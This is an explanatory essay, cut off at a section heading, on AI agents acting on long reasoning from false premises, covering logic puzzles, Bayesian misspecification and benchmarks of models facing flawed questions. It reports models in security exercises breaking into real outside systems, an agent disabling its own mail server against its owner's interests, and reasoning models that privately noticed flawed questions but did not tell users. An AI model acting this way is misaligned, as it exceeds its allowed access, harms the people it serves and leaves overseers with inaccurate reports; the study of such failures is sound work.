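# AI systems that act on long reasoning from a wrong premise

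## Valid reasoning from a false premise

An AI system reasons from a wrong premise when it draws conclusions from, or acts on, a false assumption about its task or the world. It may never have stated that assumption. Logicians have long known that an argument can be valid at every step and still reach a false conclusion if a premise is false. This became a practical concern in AI when developers began to build systems that reason at length and then act on their conclusions with little human supervision. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined security exercises in which the models were falsely told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, the models broke into real outside systems.

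### The jester's deduction

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Parable of the Dagger* (2008) shows the problem in a small example. A court jester gives his king a logic puzzle about two boxes, and the king opens the wrong one and finds an angry frog. In revenge, the king puts the jester in chains and gives him a puzzle with two new boxes. He tells the jester that one holds the key to the chains and the other holds a dagger for his heart. The first box is inscribed "Either both inscriptions are true, or both inscriptions are false." The second is inscribed "This box contains the key."

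Write A for the first inscription and B for the second. A amounts to the claim that A and B have the same truth value. Suppose A is true. Then the two match, so B is true as well. Suppose instead that A is false. Then the two do not match, and since A is false, B must be true. Either way B is true, so the key is in the second box. All four combinations can be laid side by side:

| A | B | Do A and B match? | Does this agree with A's truth value? |
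|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | yes |
| true | false | no | no |
| false | true | no | yes |
| false | false | yes | no |

Only two combinations of truth values are consistent, and B is true in both, because A ↔ (A ↔ B) is equivalent to B. The jester's reasoning is valid, but when he opens the second box he finds the dagger. "It's logically impossible!" he cries. The king answers that he merely wrote words on two boxes and then put the dagger in the second.

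With the dagger there, B is false. If A is true, the inscriptions differ, which makes A false. If A is false, they match, which makes A true. A is therefore like "this sentence is false" and can't consistently be either true or false. The jester had assumed it must be one or the other, and a reader commenting on the parable identifies this as his error, noting that he did not assume the text was true.

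That assumption is much stronger than it looks, because A can have a consistent truth value only if the key is in the second box. By assuming that A was either true or false, the jester had already assumed his conclusion, and he could not have found out whether that assumption was justified by reasoning about the inscriptions.

The jester also relied on the inscriptions to limit what the boxes could hold. Readers of the parable have argued over whether this was a separate assumption or followed from his assumption about truth values. His own words fit the second reading better, since he derives the link between inscriptions and contents rather than assuming it. Still, anyone who had first asked why writing on a lid should determine what is in the box would not have needed the subtler point about truth values. The jester had some reason not to ask, because in his own puzzle he had told the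 king aloud that exactly one inscription was true. The king copied the format but left out that guarantee.

Yudkowsky adapted the story from the logician Raymond Smullyan, whose version shows the role of the guarantee more clearly. In Smullyan's *What is the Name of This Book?*, a woman called Portia tests a suitor with two caskets, one of which holds her portrait. The inscription on the gold casket reads that the portrait is not inside, and the one on the silver casket reads "Exactly one of these two statements is true." The suitor deduces that the portrait is in the gold casket, but finds it empty. In an earlier puzzle in the series, the silver inscription reads instead that exactly one of the two caskets was made by Bellini, and an earlier Portia has told her suitor that Bellini puts only true inscriptions on his caskets and his rival Cellini only false ones. There, the same steps lead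 the suitor to the portrait. A claim about who made a casket is what Smullyan calls "a historic statement about the physical world", so it must be true or false, and the earlier Portia would have been lying if the portrait had been elsewhere. The later Portia, her descendant, promised nothing about the inscriptions, so she could put the portrait in either casket.

Smullyan then gives the unlucky suitor another chance, with three caskets, one of which contains a dagger. The suitor reasons very carefully this time but picks the casket with the dagger.

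One reader of the parable extended the trick. Someone could write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is true exactly when the earth is flat", apply the jester's method, and conclude that the earth is flat. The same steps would work for any other claim, which shows how little the method depends on the facts.

### Validity, soundness and what a reasoner can check from inside

Stanford's teaching page *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* defines premises as the statements given as evidence for an argument's conclusion. The word can usefully include anything assumed in a piece of reasoning, stated or not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are actually true. The argument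 "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; therefore all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid but not sound, because its premises are false.

On the dominant view among logicians, validity depends on form alone. A reasoner can therefore test it by going back over the steps, without looking at anything else. Whether the premises are true is a separate test, and the steps contain no answer to it. *The Parable of Hemlock* (2008), Yudkowsky's companion piece, puts this in terms of probability. An observation E counts as evidence for a hypothesis H only if E is likelier when H is true than when H is false. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect:

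odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Let E be the discovery that an argument is valid. Validity doesn't depend on whether Socrates is mortal or where the king put the dagger, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A system that rechecks its deduction a hundred times may learn a good deal about the deduction, but it gets no new evidence about where the dagger is.

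If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. When the jester saw the dagger, he had proof that one of his assumptions was wrong, but he protested that the dagger could not be there. Logic alone also doesn't show which premise to drop. In the hemlock story, a philosophy student is certain that Socrates will die of the poison, because all men are mortal and Socrates is a man. When Socrates drinks it and survives, the student keeps the premise that all men are mortal and validly concludes that Socrates is not a man.

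A good outcome does not show that a premise is true either, since a valid argument with false premises can still have a true conclusion. If the king had put the key in the second box, the jester would have gone free and trusted his method the next time.

Strictly, these two tests apply to deduction. Most of an AI system's reasoning in practice is inductive, meaning that its premises give some support to the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The tests still apply in a looser form, since we can check how well the steps support the conclusion and whether the premises are true.

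### A wrong step, a wrong premise, a missing premise

An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. The premises and conclusion are all true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a papal gardener might live there too. The error is in a reasoning step, and anyone who rereads the argument carefully enough can find it.

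*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a diagnosis of how AI systems break down on long tasks, has a category for wrong premises called "False Assumption". The system treats a pattern from past experience as universally true and does not verify that it holds in the present environment. It may call a software function that does not exist, take the usual reading of a goal for the intended one, or infer a cause from a correlation. Each step can look coherent while the whole run rests on the mistake, so rereading the reasoning does not expose it. To find the mistake, the system has to check the environment, and it needs some reason to do so.

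A premise is missing when the reasoning never represents a relevant fact. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI system that had to choose between obeying its owner and keeping a secret for somebody else. It disabled its own mail server without considering that its owner would also lose the use of it. It had milder options, such as asking the other person to change a password. *Agents of Chaos* compares the case to the frame problem of early AI, the difficulty of specifying for a rule-based program everything that an action changes and everything it leaves unchanged. A closely related problem in statistics is the misspecified model, a set of hypotheses about the world that does not include the true one.

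There is no sharp line between a wrong premise and a missing one, because an omission can always be restated as a false belief, here "nobody else needs this mail server". But nobody had written that belief down, so a check that goes through the stated premises one at a time would have missed it. The jester's case is also borderline, because he could have listed every sentence he had read and heard, confirmed each one, and still opened the second box.

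### From a conclusion to an event

A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces new text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, reports particular gains by these models in mathematics, coding and science. The chain of thought helps explain why a model did something, but Anthropic cautions that models do not always write down everything that affects their output. A premise can therefore influence a model's answer or action without appearing in the text.

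An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps, with little or no human input between them. Developers build one by surrounding a model with software, often called scaffolding, that lets it plan and pursue a goal. The model issues a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next, in a cycle that can repeat for hours.

If the jester had only been giving advice, he would have told someone that the key was in the second box, and that person could have hesitated. A chatbot with a wrong premise is in this position, but an agent acts on its conclusion, as the jester did when he opened the box. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should more often decline to proceed, names several features of agents that make their errors hard to manage. Many of their actions, such as deleting a record, sending a message or completing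 a payment, are difficult or impossible to undo. If an agent makes an unverified assumption early on, every later step builds on it, until the agent is working from accumulated inferences rather than verified facts. Agents also usually proceed silently, without logging what they did not know or what they guessed instead, so there is no natural moment for a person to step in.

A model behaving well in conversation is also weak evidence that it will behave well when it acts as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. It also reports that incidents are increasing as agents become more widely used, though these include misuse and security failures unrelated to false premises.

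### The worry in four claims

Developers have some version of this worry about their own products. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, warns that "a seemingly reasonable chain of logic" can lead to conclusions that would do harm if the model acted on them. Anthropic attributes this risk to the model's situation rather than to inferior reasoning: the model often has limited context, cannot always verify what it hears, may be the target of deliberate deception, and runs in so many conversations that one error can repeat across them. The worry combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

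1. A capable system can hold a wrong premise. This is the easiest of the four to accept, because the fault need not lie in the system. The false statement may come from its instructions, as it did in Anthropic's security exercises, and skill at deduction is no protection against it.

2. More reasoning does not reliably expose the wrong premise. The argument from validity supports this, but only up to a point. Rechecking the steps cannot reveal where the dagger is. Further reasoning can, however, draw out a consequence that nobody had noticed, and an agent with tools can then go and test it. Yudkowsky makes the same allowance for logic, which can tell people what their existing beliefs already imply and they have not yet worked out. How often models use their extra reasoning in this way is a question for experiments.

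3. Confidence stays high against contrary evidence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* describes a confirmation bias that sets in as runs grow longer, in which the agent reads intermediate results as support when they ought to send it back to its premises. The hemlock student does something similar in a single step. A description of the pattern does not settle how common it is, or whether it grows weaker in newer models.

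4. The system acts before anyone corrects it. This depends as much on the people and software around the system as on the system itself. If an agent must wait for approval before it deletes anything, it can be as wrong as the jester about a deletion and do no damage, provided that the person who approves does not share its premise.

Harm by this route requires all four claims to hold, so its probability on a given task is the chance that the system starts from a wrong premise, times the chance that its reasoning then fails to expose the error, and so on for the remaining claims. If any factor is small, the product is small. An agent that often starts out mistaken but stops to ask may therefore be safer than one that is seldom mistaken and never asks. The same harm can also occur without the third claim, because a system might doubt its premise, or have good evidence that it is false, and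 go ahead anyway. In that case, correcting the premise would not be enough to stop it.

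## Confidence within a model and confidence in the model

A reasoner can grow steadily surer of something false even if it weighs each piece of evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. This can happen when the truth is not among the possibilities it considers.

### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian reasoner begins with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a probability, its prior. When evidence arrives, the reasoner multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability that the evidence would have had if that hypothesis were true, which statisticians call the likelihood. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability of a hypothesis, its posterior, serves as the prior for whatever evidence comes next. Written in probabilities and not in odds, Bayes' rule for a hypothesis H and evidence E is

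P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E) is the likelihood averaged over every hypothesis on the list, weighted by the priors. Because of that last term, the rule only compares hypotheses with each other. If all of them made the evidence very improbable, the rescaling hides the fact, and the least bad hypothesis can still end up with a posterior close to 1.

Suppose an agent starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and that it lands heads 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for 50% by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If the coin is fair, 20 tosses typically give about ten heads and ten tails, which brings the odds to about 87 to 1 in favour of 50%. In natural logarithms, a head adds about 0.92 to the log odds and a tail subtracts about 0.47, so a fair coin adds about 0.22 per toss on average.

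In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) summarise the classical guarantee behind this good behaviour. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the truth, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses considered and the data are informative enough to distinguish it from the others.

### When every hypothesis is false

Now let the coin land heads 80% of the time, while the agent goes on considering only 50% and 20%. Each toss adds on average

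0.8 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.64

to the log odds for 50%. Twenty tosses typically include 16 heads, which put the odds at about 355,000 to 1, and the chance of 16 or more heads is about 63%. The agent has made no arithmetical mistake and ignored no evidence. Yet its odds are about 4,000 times as high as a coin that really was fair would typically have produced, because every head that replaces a tail multiplies them by four. The agent's confidence rises as the fit of its favourite hypothesis gets worse:

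| Heads in 20 tosses | Odds for 50% over 20% | Chance of at least that many heads from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 to 1 | 59% |
| 13 | 5,600 to 1 | 13% |
| 16 | 355,000 to 1 | 0.6% |
| 18 | 5.7 million to 1 | 0.02% |

The odds express confidence within the model. The percentages on the right are relevant to how much confidence the model itself deserves, and Bayes' rule does not use them.

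The agent's model is misspecified, as nearly all models are in practice, according to Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Which false hypothesis wins depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If q(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and p(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, then

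D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

with the sum running over all outcomes. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. For the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the 50% hypothesis has a divergence of 0.19 and the 20% hypothesis one of 0.83. The gap between them is 0.64, exactly what each toss adds on average to the log odds.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior eventually stays within a particular set of hypotheses, which depends on the model, the prior and the actual source of the data. Forty years later Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for much richer models that it concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Gelman and Shalizi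 give the speed. After n observations, a hypothesis θ has a posterior of roughly

p(θ) × exp{ −n ( d(θ) − d* ) }

before rescaling, where p(θ) is its prior, d(θ) its divergence per observation and d* the smallest divergence on the list. Only the gap between d(θ) and d* matters. If the best hypothesis is dreadful and its rivals are worse, the rivals still lose probability exponentially fast.

An agent can even be very certain without having a stable belief. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers only two chances of heads, 20% and 80%, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 80% by four and each tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on how far heads lead tails. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten either way is ordinary, and it gives odds of about a million to one. The agent will usually be very sure of one false hypothesis or the other, and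 because the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, it will go back and forth between them forever.

According to Jewson, the effect of a misspecified model generally persists as observations accumulate, unlike the influence of a badly chosen prior, which fades. With a correct model and plentiful data, a range to which the posterior assigns 95% probability will contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments, but this isn't guaranteed when the model is misspecified.

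An agent whose list of hypotheses omits the truth has no internal warning of the omission. Gelman and Shalizi write that the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". They add that such an agent still takes the classical guarantee of reaching the truth to apply, so it assigns probability zero to ever seeing data that would keep it from the truth.

Language models keep no explicit list of hypotheses and do not update by Bayes' rule, so these theorems do not describe them directly. The theorems do show that even ideal updating would not be enough to correct a wrong premise. Suppose an operator has falsely told an agent that it has no internet access. When a server behaves strangely, the agent may weigh several explanations, such as a bug in the simulation or a trick by the people who designed the exercise, and update flawlessly among them. If every explanation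 assumes that the server is simulated, each surprise will only raise the probability of whichever one fits least badly. The same mechanism can weaken a machine's reason to defer to people if its model of what they want is wrong.

An agent also influences the evidence it sees. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study a learner that takes an action each period, observes the consequence and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs within a model that may be wrong. Different actions can produce different evidence, so the hypothesis closest to the truth may depend on the learner's past actions. In some settings, its actions never converge.

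### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Anyone who hears the coin agent's figure of 355,000 to 1 can reasonably ask how much of it to believe. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave a general answer for risk estimates: Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the event that a catastrophe occurs and A the event that the argument about it is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A). The quantity that matters to everyone else is

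P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In one worked case, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

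The same formula applies to a single premise. Imagine an agent about to delete some records in what it takes to be a test copy of a database. It calculates the chance of serious damage as 1 in 1,000 if the premise holds. If the database is actually the live one, the chance is 1 in 2, and the agent is wrong about such things 1 time in 20. The true risk is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6%, which is 26 times the internal figure. If the agent now refines its calculation until the internal figure is one in a million, the total falls only to 2.5%. If it checks which database it is connected to and so cuts the chance of a wrong premise to 1 in 200, the total falls to about 0.35%.

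Ord and colleagues point out that the correction matters when the internal figure is very small and the stakes are very high. An internal figure of 10% would hardly move. They accept that extra uncertainty can generally lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when an argument puts a probability extremely close to zero, almost any value it might take if the argument fails will be higher. The same correction can lower estimates that are very close to 100%.

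Reliable values for P(not A) are hard to get. Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough lower bound, citing an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Calibration tests can give a comparable figure for an AI system, but only if some of the test questions have wrong premises. A system cannot fully allow for flaws in its argument within the argument itself, because that would take a further argument about the first one, which could also be flawed.

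Particle physics provided the main test case. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the chance of its producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each of the roughly 30 steps in the analysis had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimate itself. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a gap in the argument, but only after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had counted the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but observers on any surviving planet would see the same thing, even if planets were often destroyed. The repaired argument gave an even lower bound, below one in a trillion per year. The flaw was therefore harmless, but nobody knew that during the five years before it was found.

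According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. When an argument yields a probability that small, the total risk depends almost entirely on how likely the argument is to be wrong.

Ord and colleagues look for where an argument might fail by separating its background theory, the particular model built on that theory, and the calculations. Only errors in the calculations correspond to invalid steps. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and the conduction of heat. He did not know about radioactivity,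 which supplies extra heat, and checking his equations more carefully would not have revealed it.

### Chains and cables

Long arguments need two kinds of reliability, in their steps and in what they start from. Suppose a premise has an 80% chance of being true and the reasoning built on it has twenty steps, each correct 99% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently of each other and of the premise, the chance that everything is right is

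0.8 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.65

If each step is correct 99.99% of the time instead of 99%, the chance of success rises to about 80%, and further improvement in the steps cannot raise it above that. The share of failures caused by the wrong premise rises from a little over half to about 99%. A developer who improves a model's reasoning but not its premises will therefore see fewer failures, but nearly all of the remaining ones will begin with a wrong premise.

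Length matters much less once the steps are very reliable. Two hundred steps at 99% bring the total down to about 11%, while two hundred at 99.99% leave it at 78%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a wrong premise always leads to a wrong conclusion. A single model's errors are probably not independent, because a misunderstanding at one step tends to recur at others. Without independence, the chance that the premise and all twenty steps are right can be anywhere from 60% to 80% if each step is 99% reliable. It cannot exceed 80%, because that is the chance that the premise is right. If arguments with a false premise still reached a true conclusion a quarter of the time, the chance of a true conclusion could be as high as 85%. Testing the premise along the way also weakens the second assumption, and is more useful because it can catch the error before it reaches the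 conclusion.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different remedy in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868). He criticised philosophers who relied on "a single thread of inference depending often upon inconspicuous premisses". He argued that reasoning should form a cable, whose fibres may be slender if there are enough of them, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. A chain can in fact be less reliable than its weakest link. In the example above, the weakest link is the premise, at 80%, but the whole chain is at only 65%.

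A cable does much better. Three independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with an 80% chance of being sound, all fail only 0.8% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve. If the three are otherwise perfect but share a premise with an 80% chance of being true, they all fail 20% of the time, and the second and third add nothing. Likewise, ten arguments that an agent constructs from the same mistaken briefing amount to a single fibre. Peirce wanted his fibres "intimately connected" as well as numerous, which is reasonable if he meant that they should support one another but dangerous if they share a source.

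The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in a way that Ord and colleagues commend. Each of their arguments covers some of the possibilities left open if the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would decay at once. If that is wrong, a dangerous outcome would still require stable black holes to shed their electric charge quickly, which present physics seems to rule out. If that is wrong too, the effects of cosmic rays on dense stars limit how fast such black holes could grow, because the stars have survived far longer than rapid growth would allow.

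### Repairs and what they cost

An agent can add "none of the above" to a list of hypotheses that omits the true one, but it can't update that entry's probability without knowing how probable the evidence would be if every listed hypothesis were false. An unspecified hypothesis doesn't determine that likelihood. Gelman and Shalizi warn that even if someone could calculate it, the catch-all entry would in general have substantial effects rather than make a small correction.

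In the coin example, we can show this by inventing a likelihood. The agent gives 1% of its prior to the hypothesis that the coin has some other bias, with every value equally likely, and splits the rest evenly between a 50% and a 20% chance of heads. After 16 heads in 20 tosses, the new hypothesis has a posterior of about 17%. After 80 heads in 100, the odds favor it by about 470,000 to 1. The repair works here only because the new hypothesis is itself a precise model, which assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and no memory. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the repaired agent would settle on 50% and never notice that it could predict every toss.

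Jewson reviews methods that deliberately weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power w, often called the learning rate. A value below 1 makes the posterior change more slowly. With w at 0.4, the coin agent's odds after 16 heads in 20 tosses would be about 166 to 1 instead of 355,000 to 1. The agent still moves towards the same false hypothesis, and somebody has to choose w.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer to test the model directly, by simulating new data from the fitted model and checking whether they resemble the real data. In the coin example, a fair coin produces 16 or more heads in 20 tosses only 0.6% of the time, so something is wrong with the model, however large the posterior. This test works without a rival hypothesis. Physicists knew from the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies that Newtonian mechanics had problems before anyone had proposed relativity.

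Their own research shows what such a test can reveal. They first modelled how income affects voting in the United States by letting each state lean more or less Republican while income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves against the survey responses showed that this model was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state as well, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They worked out what to add by looking at where the first model fit poorly, not by computing the probability that any model was true.

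An analyst who tests a model has to choose which feature of the data to examine. A test of whether each toss depends on the one before would not have detected the coin's bias. Passing a test is weak evidence for a model unless the test would probably have caught the error. With enough data, almost any model fails some test, since all models are approximations, so the analyst must also judge which failures matter. Some wrong premises leave no trace in the data. If the live database and the test copy hold the same records, every query will return what the agent expects, and the agent cannot learn from the results which one it is about to change.

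Infra-Bayesianism is a more radical repair, which changes what counts as a hypothesis. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2020) observe that an agent in the real world is part of that world, which also contains other agents at least as complex as itself, so no hypothesis simple enough for the agent to compute can describe the whole world exactly. They therefore let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, which amounts to a partial description. In one of their examples, the agent can learn that every other digit in a sequence is 0 without making any claim about the digits in between.

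An agent using such a hypothesis calculates each action's expected result under every distribution in the set, then picks the action whose worst expected result is best. Suppose the agent is offered a bet on tails with the earlier 80% coin that wins $1.10 or loses $1. An agent that has become certain of 50% expects to gain 5 cents per toss but actually loses 58 cents on average. An agent that assumes only that the bias is somewhere between 20% and 90% declines the bet because its worst case is an expected loss. For the same reason, it also declines the same bet on heads, which would have earned an average of 68 cents per toss.

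*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation of that trade-off, in which agents chose repeatedly between two options. In risky worlds, the option that usually gave the higher reward occasionally brought a loss of 1,000. When 99% of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that initially assigned only a 1% probability to being in a risky world had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When 99% of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but it typically fell about 40 points short of the best possible reward, compared with 0.4 points for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

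The prior in that experiment was badly wrong but still gave the truth some probability, so the experiment did not test a list of hypotheses from which the truth was missing. The problems were also tiny, and the computation may be prohibitive for larger ones. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found an efficiently solvable special case of learning with such hypotheses, but showed that several small generalisations of it are NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists for them unless P = NP.

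The method still relies on a version of the original assumption. In the setting that Kosoy and Pathak study, at least one of the partial descriptions on the list has to be correct. This is much weaker than requiring the whole truth to be on the list, but an agent can still fail to meet it. If our cautious agent had allowed only for biases between 20% and 50%, the bet on tails at slightly better odds would have had an acceptable worst case, and the agent would have lost money despite its caution.

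### When a wrong model is good enough

Every model is wrong, including the Newtonian mechanics that engineers use every day, so misspecification alone cannot be a reason to distrust one. Ord and colleagues ask whether a theory or model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the features that matter as precisely as the purpose demands. They note that Newton's theory is adequate for many purposes but hopeless for electron orbitals. Gelman and Shalizi similarly hold that a model has to resemble the source of the data closely enough in the respects that matter.

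Which of a model's errors matter depends on the decision. If the agent that believes the coin is fair is offered a bet on heads that wins $4 or loses $1, it accepts because it expects to gain $1.50 per toss, and it actually gains $3 on average. The same false belief lost it money on tails, but does no harm here because it only leads the agent to underestimate a bet that it still accepts. Testing the agent on bets about heads would therefore give its operators a poor idea of how it would do on tails.

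The Kullback-Leibler divergence severely penalizes a hypothesis for giving a very low probability to something that happens, so a few freak observations can determine which hypothesis counts as closest. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) notes that the closest hypothesis may then not be meaningful or desirable. Rare events that have not happened yet cause the opposite problem, because a model that omits them can predict ordinary cases very well for a long time and still miss a catastrophe.

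Even a mild and apparently helpful departure from a model's assumptions can lead to bad predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data in which the best prediction was always zero. About half the points were scattered randomly around zero, and the rest were exactly zero. The model's only error was to assume the same amount of scatter everywhere, and it included the correct prediction rule with a substantial prior. As the data grew, the posterior favoured increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly, even though the points at exactly zero would be expected to make the correct rule easier to find. This happened because a blend of many such curves gave the observed data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis could, and Bayes' rule favours higher probability even when the resulting predictions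 are less accurate.

Ordinary updating worked very well when Grünwald and van Ommen made the scatter uniform, so that the model was correct. Updating also worked when they lowered the learning rate to about 0.4, a value their method chose from the data. They say further study is needed on whether similar failures occur with real-world data.

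## Whether longer reasoning exposes a false premise

A model that reasons for longer might be more likely to discover that its premise is false, because each extra step is another chance to derive something that contradicts the premise. The jester could have found his mistake by asking what would follow if the dagger were in the second box. But a model might also take the premise for granted at every step, in which case the extra reasoning would only build on the mistake.

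Since 2025 several groups have tested these two expectations by giving language models questions with something wrong in them. A model passes if it points out the flaw and fails if it answers as though nothing were the matter. To pass, it has to notice the flaw and then mention it in its answer:

P(flaw reported) = P(flaw noticed) × P(flaw reported | flaw noticed)

Researchers can read a reasoning model's chain of thought as well as its answer, so they can estimate the two factors separately, at least roughly. Longer reasoning could raise the first and lower the second.

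### Questions with a premise removed

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", and 940 flawed word problems. In some of the word problems, the question didn't match the story. For example, a story about Paco's cookies ended by asking how many pencils someone had. In others, they deleted one necessary condition. They define a premise as missing if the full question has exactly one valid answer and the question without that premise does not.

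They tested seven reasoning models and five ordinary ones, which had no special training to reason at length. The table gives results for some of them on 582 school problems, each with a number deleted. Length is in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Type | Length, intact question | Length, broken question | Said that something was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
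| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | ordinary | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | ordinary | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |

Most of the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a question was missing a number, and they were less likely than the ordinary models to identify the omission. Asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. On complete questions, the reasoning models scored slightly higher, at 93% to 97% compared with 89% to 94% for the ordinary models.

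Reasoning at length does not inevitably lead to the failure seen in DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more than twice as much about broken questions, but it had the highest detection rate of the twelve models on this set, and it detected 99% of the mismatched stories. On a few dozen competition problems, where finding the gap requires mathematics, o1 caught 30.8%, twice GPT-4o's rate, though Gemma 2 caught 38.5%.

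Two reasoning models usually noticed a problem with the question in their chains of thought but seldom told the user. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each step of four models' reasoning for doubts about whether the question could be answered. DeepSeek-R1 voiced such a doubt in 95.5% of its responses, typically around the second step of more than fifty. Even if all its reports to the user grew out of these doubts, it reported the problem in only about 17% of those responses. QwQ-32B voiced a doubt in 99.6% of its responses but told the user about the problem only 10.1% of the time.

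Reasoning models often write "wait" and "maybe", but habit alone doesn't explain these doubts. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times in an average response to a broken question and about 4 times for an intact one, a much bigger difference than the extra length explains. After it detected a problem, it reread the question, guessed what the user meant, proposed an assumption, doubted the assumption and started again. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same gap in reasoning models, which can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

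The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises, some involve outdated information, and many leave out a necessary detail. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The study tested 20 models, including two reasoning models that it could compare directly with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek-R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. With reasoning training, the models rightly declined to give a definite answer 24% less often on average. Two pairs are a small sample, but the comparison is cleaner than one between unrelated models. Here too the chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than the answers did.

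### Planted errors, with and without a warning

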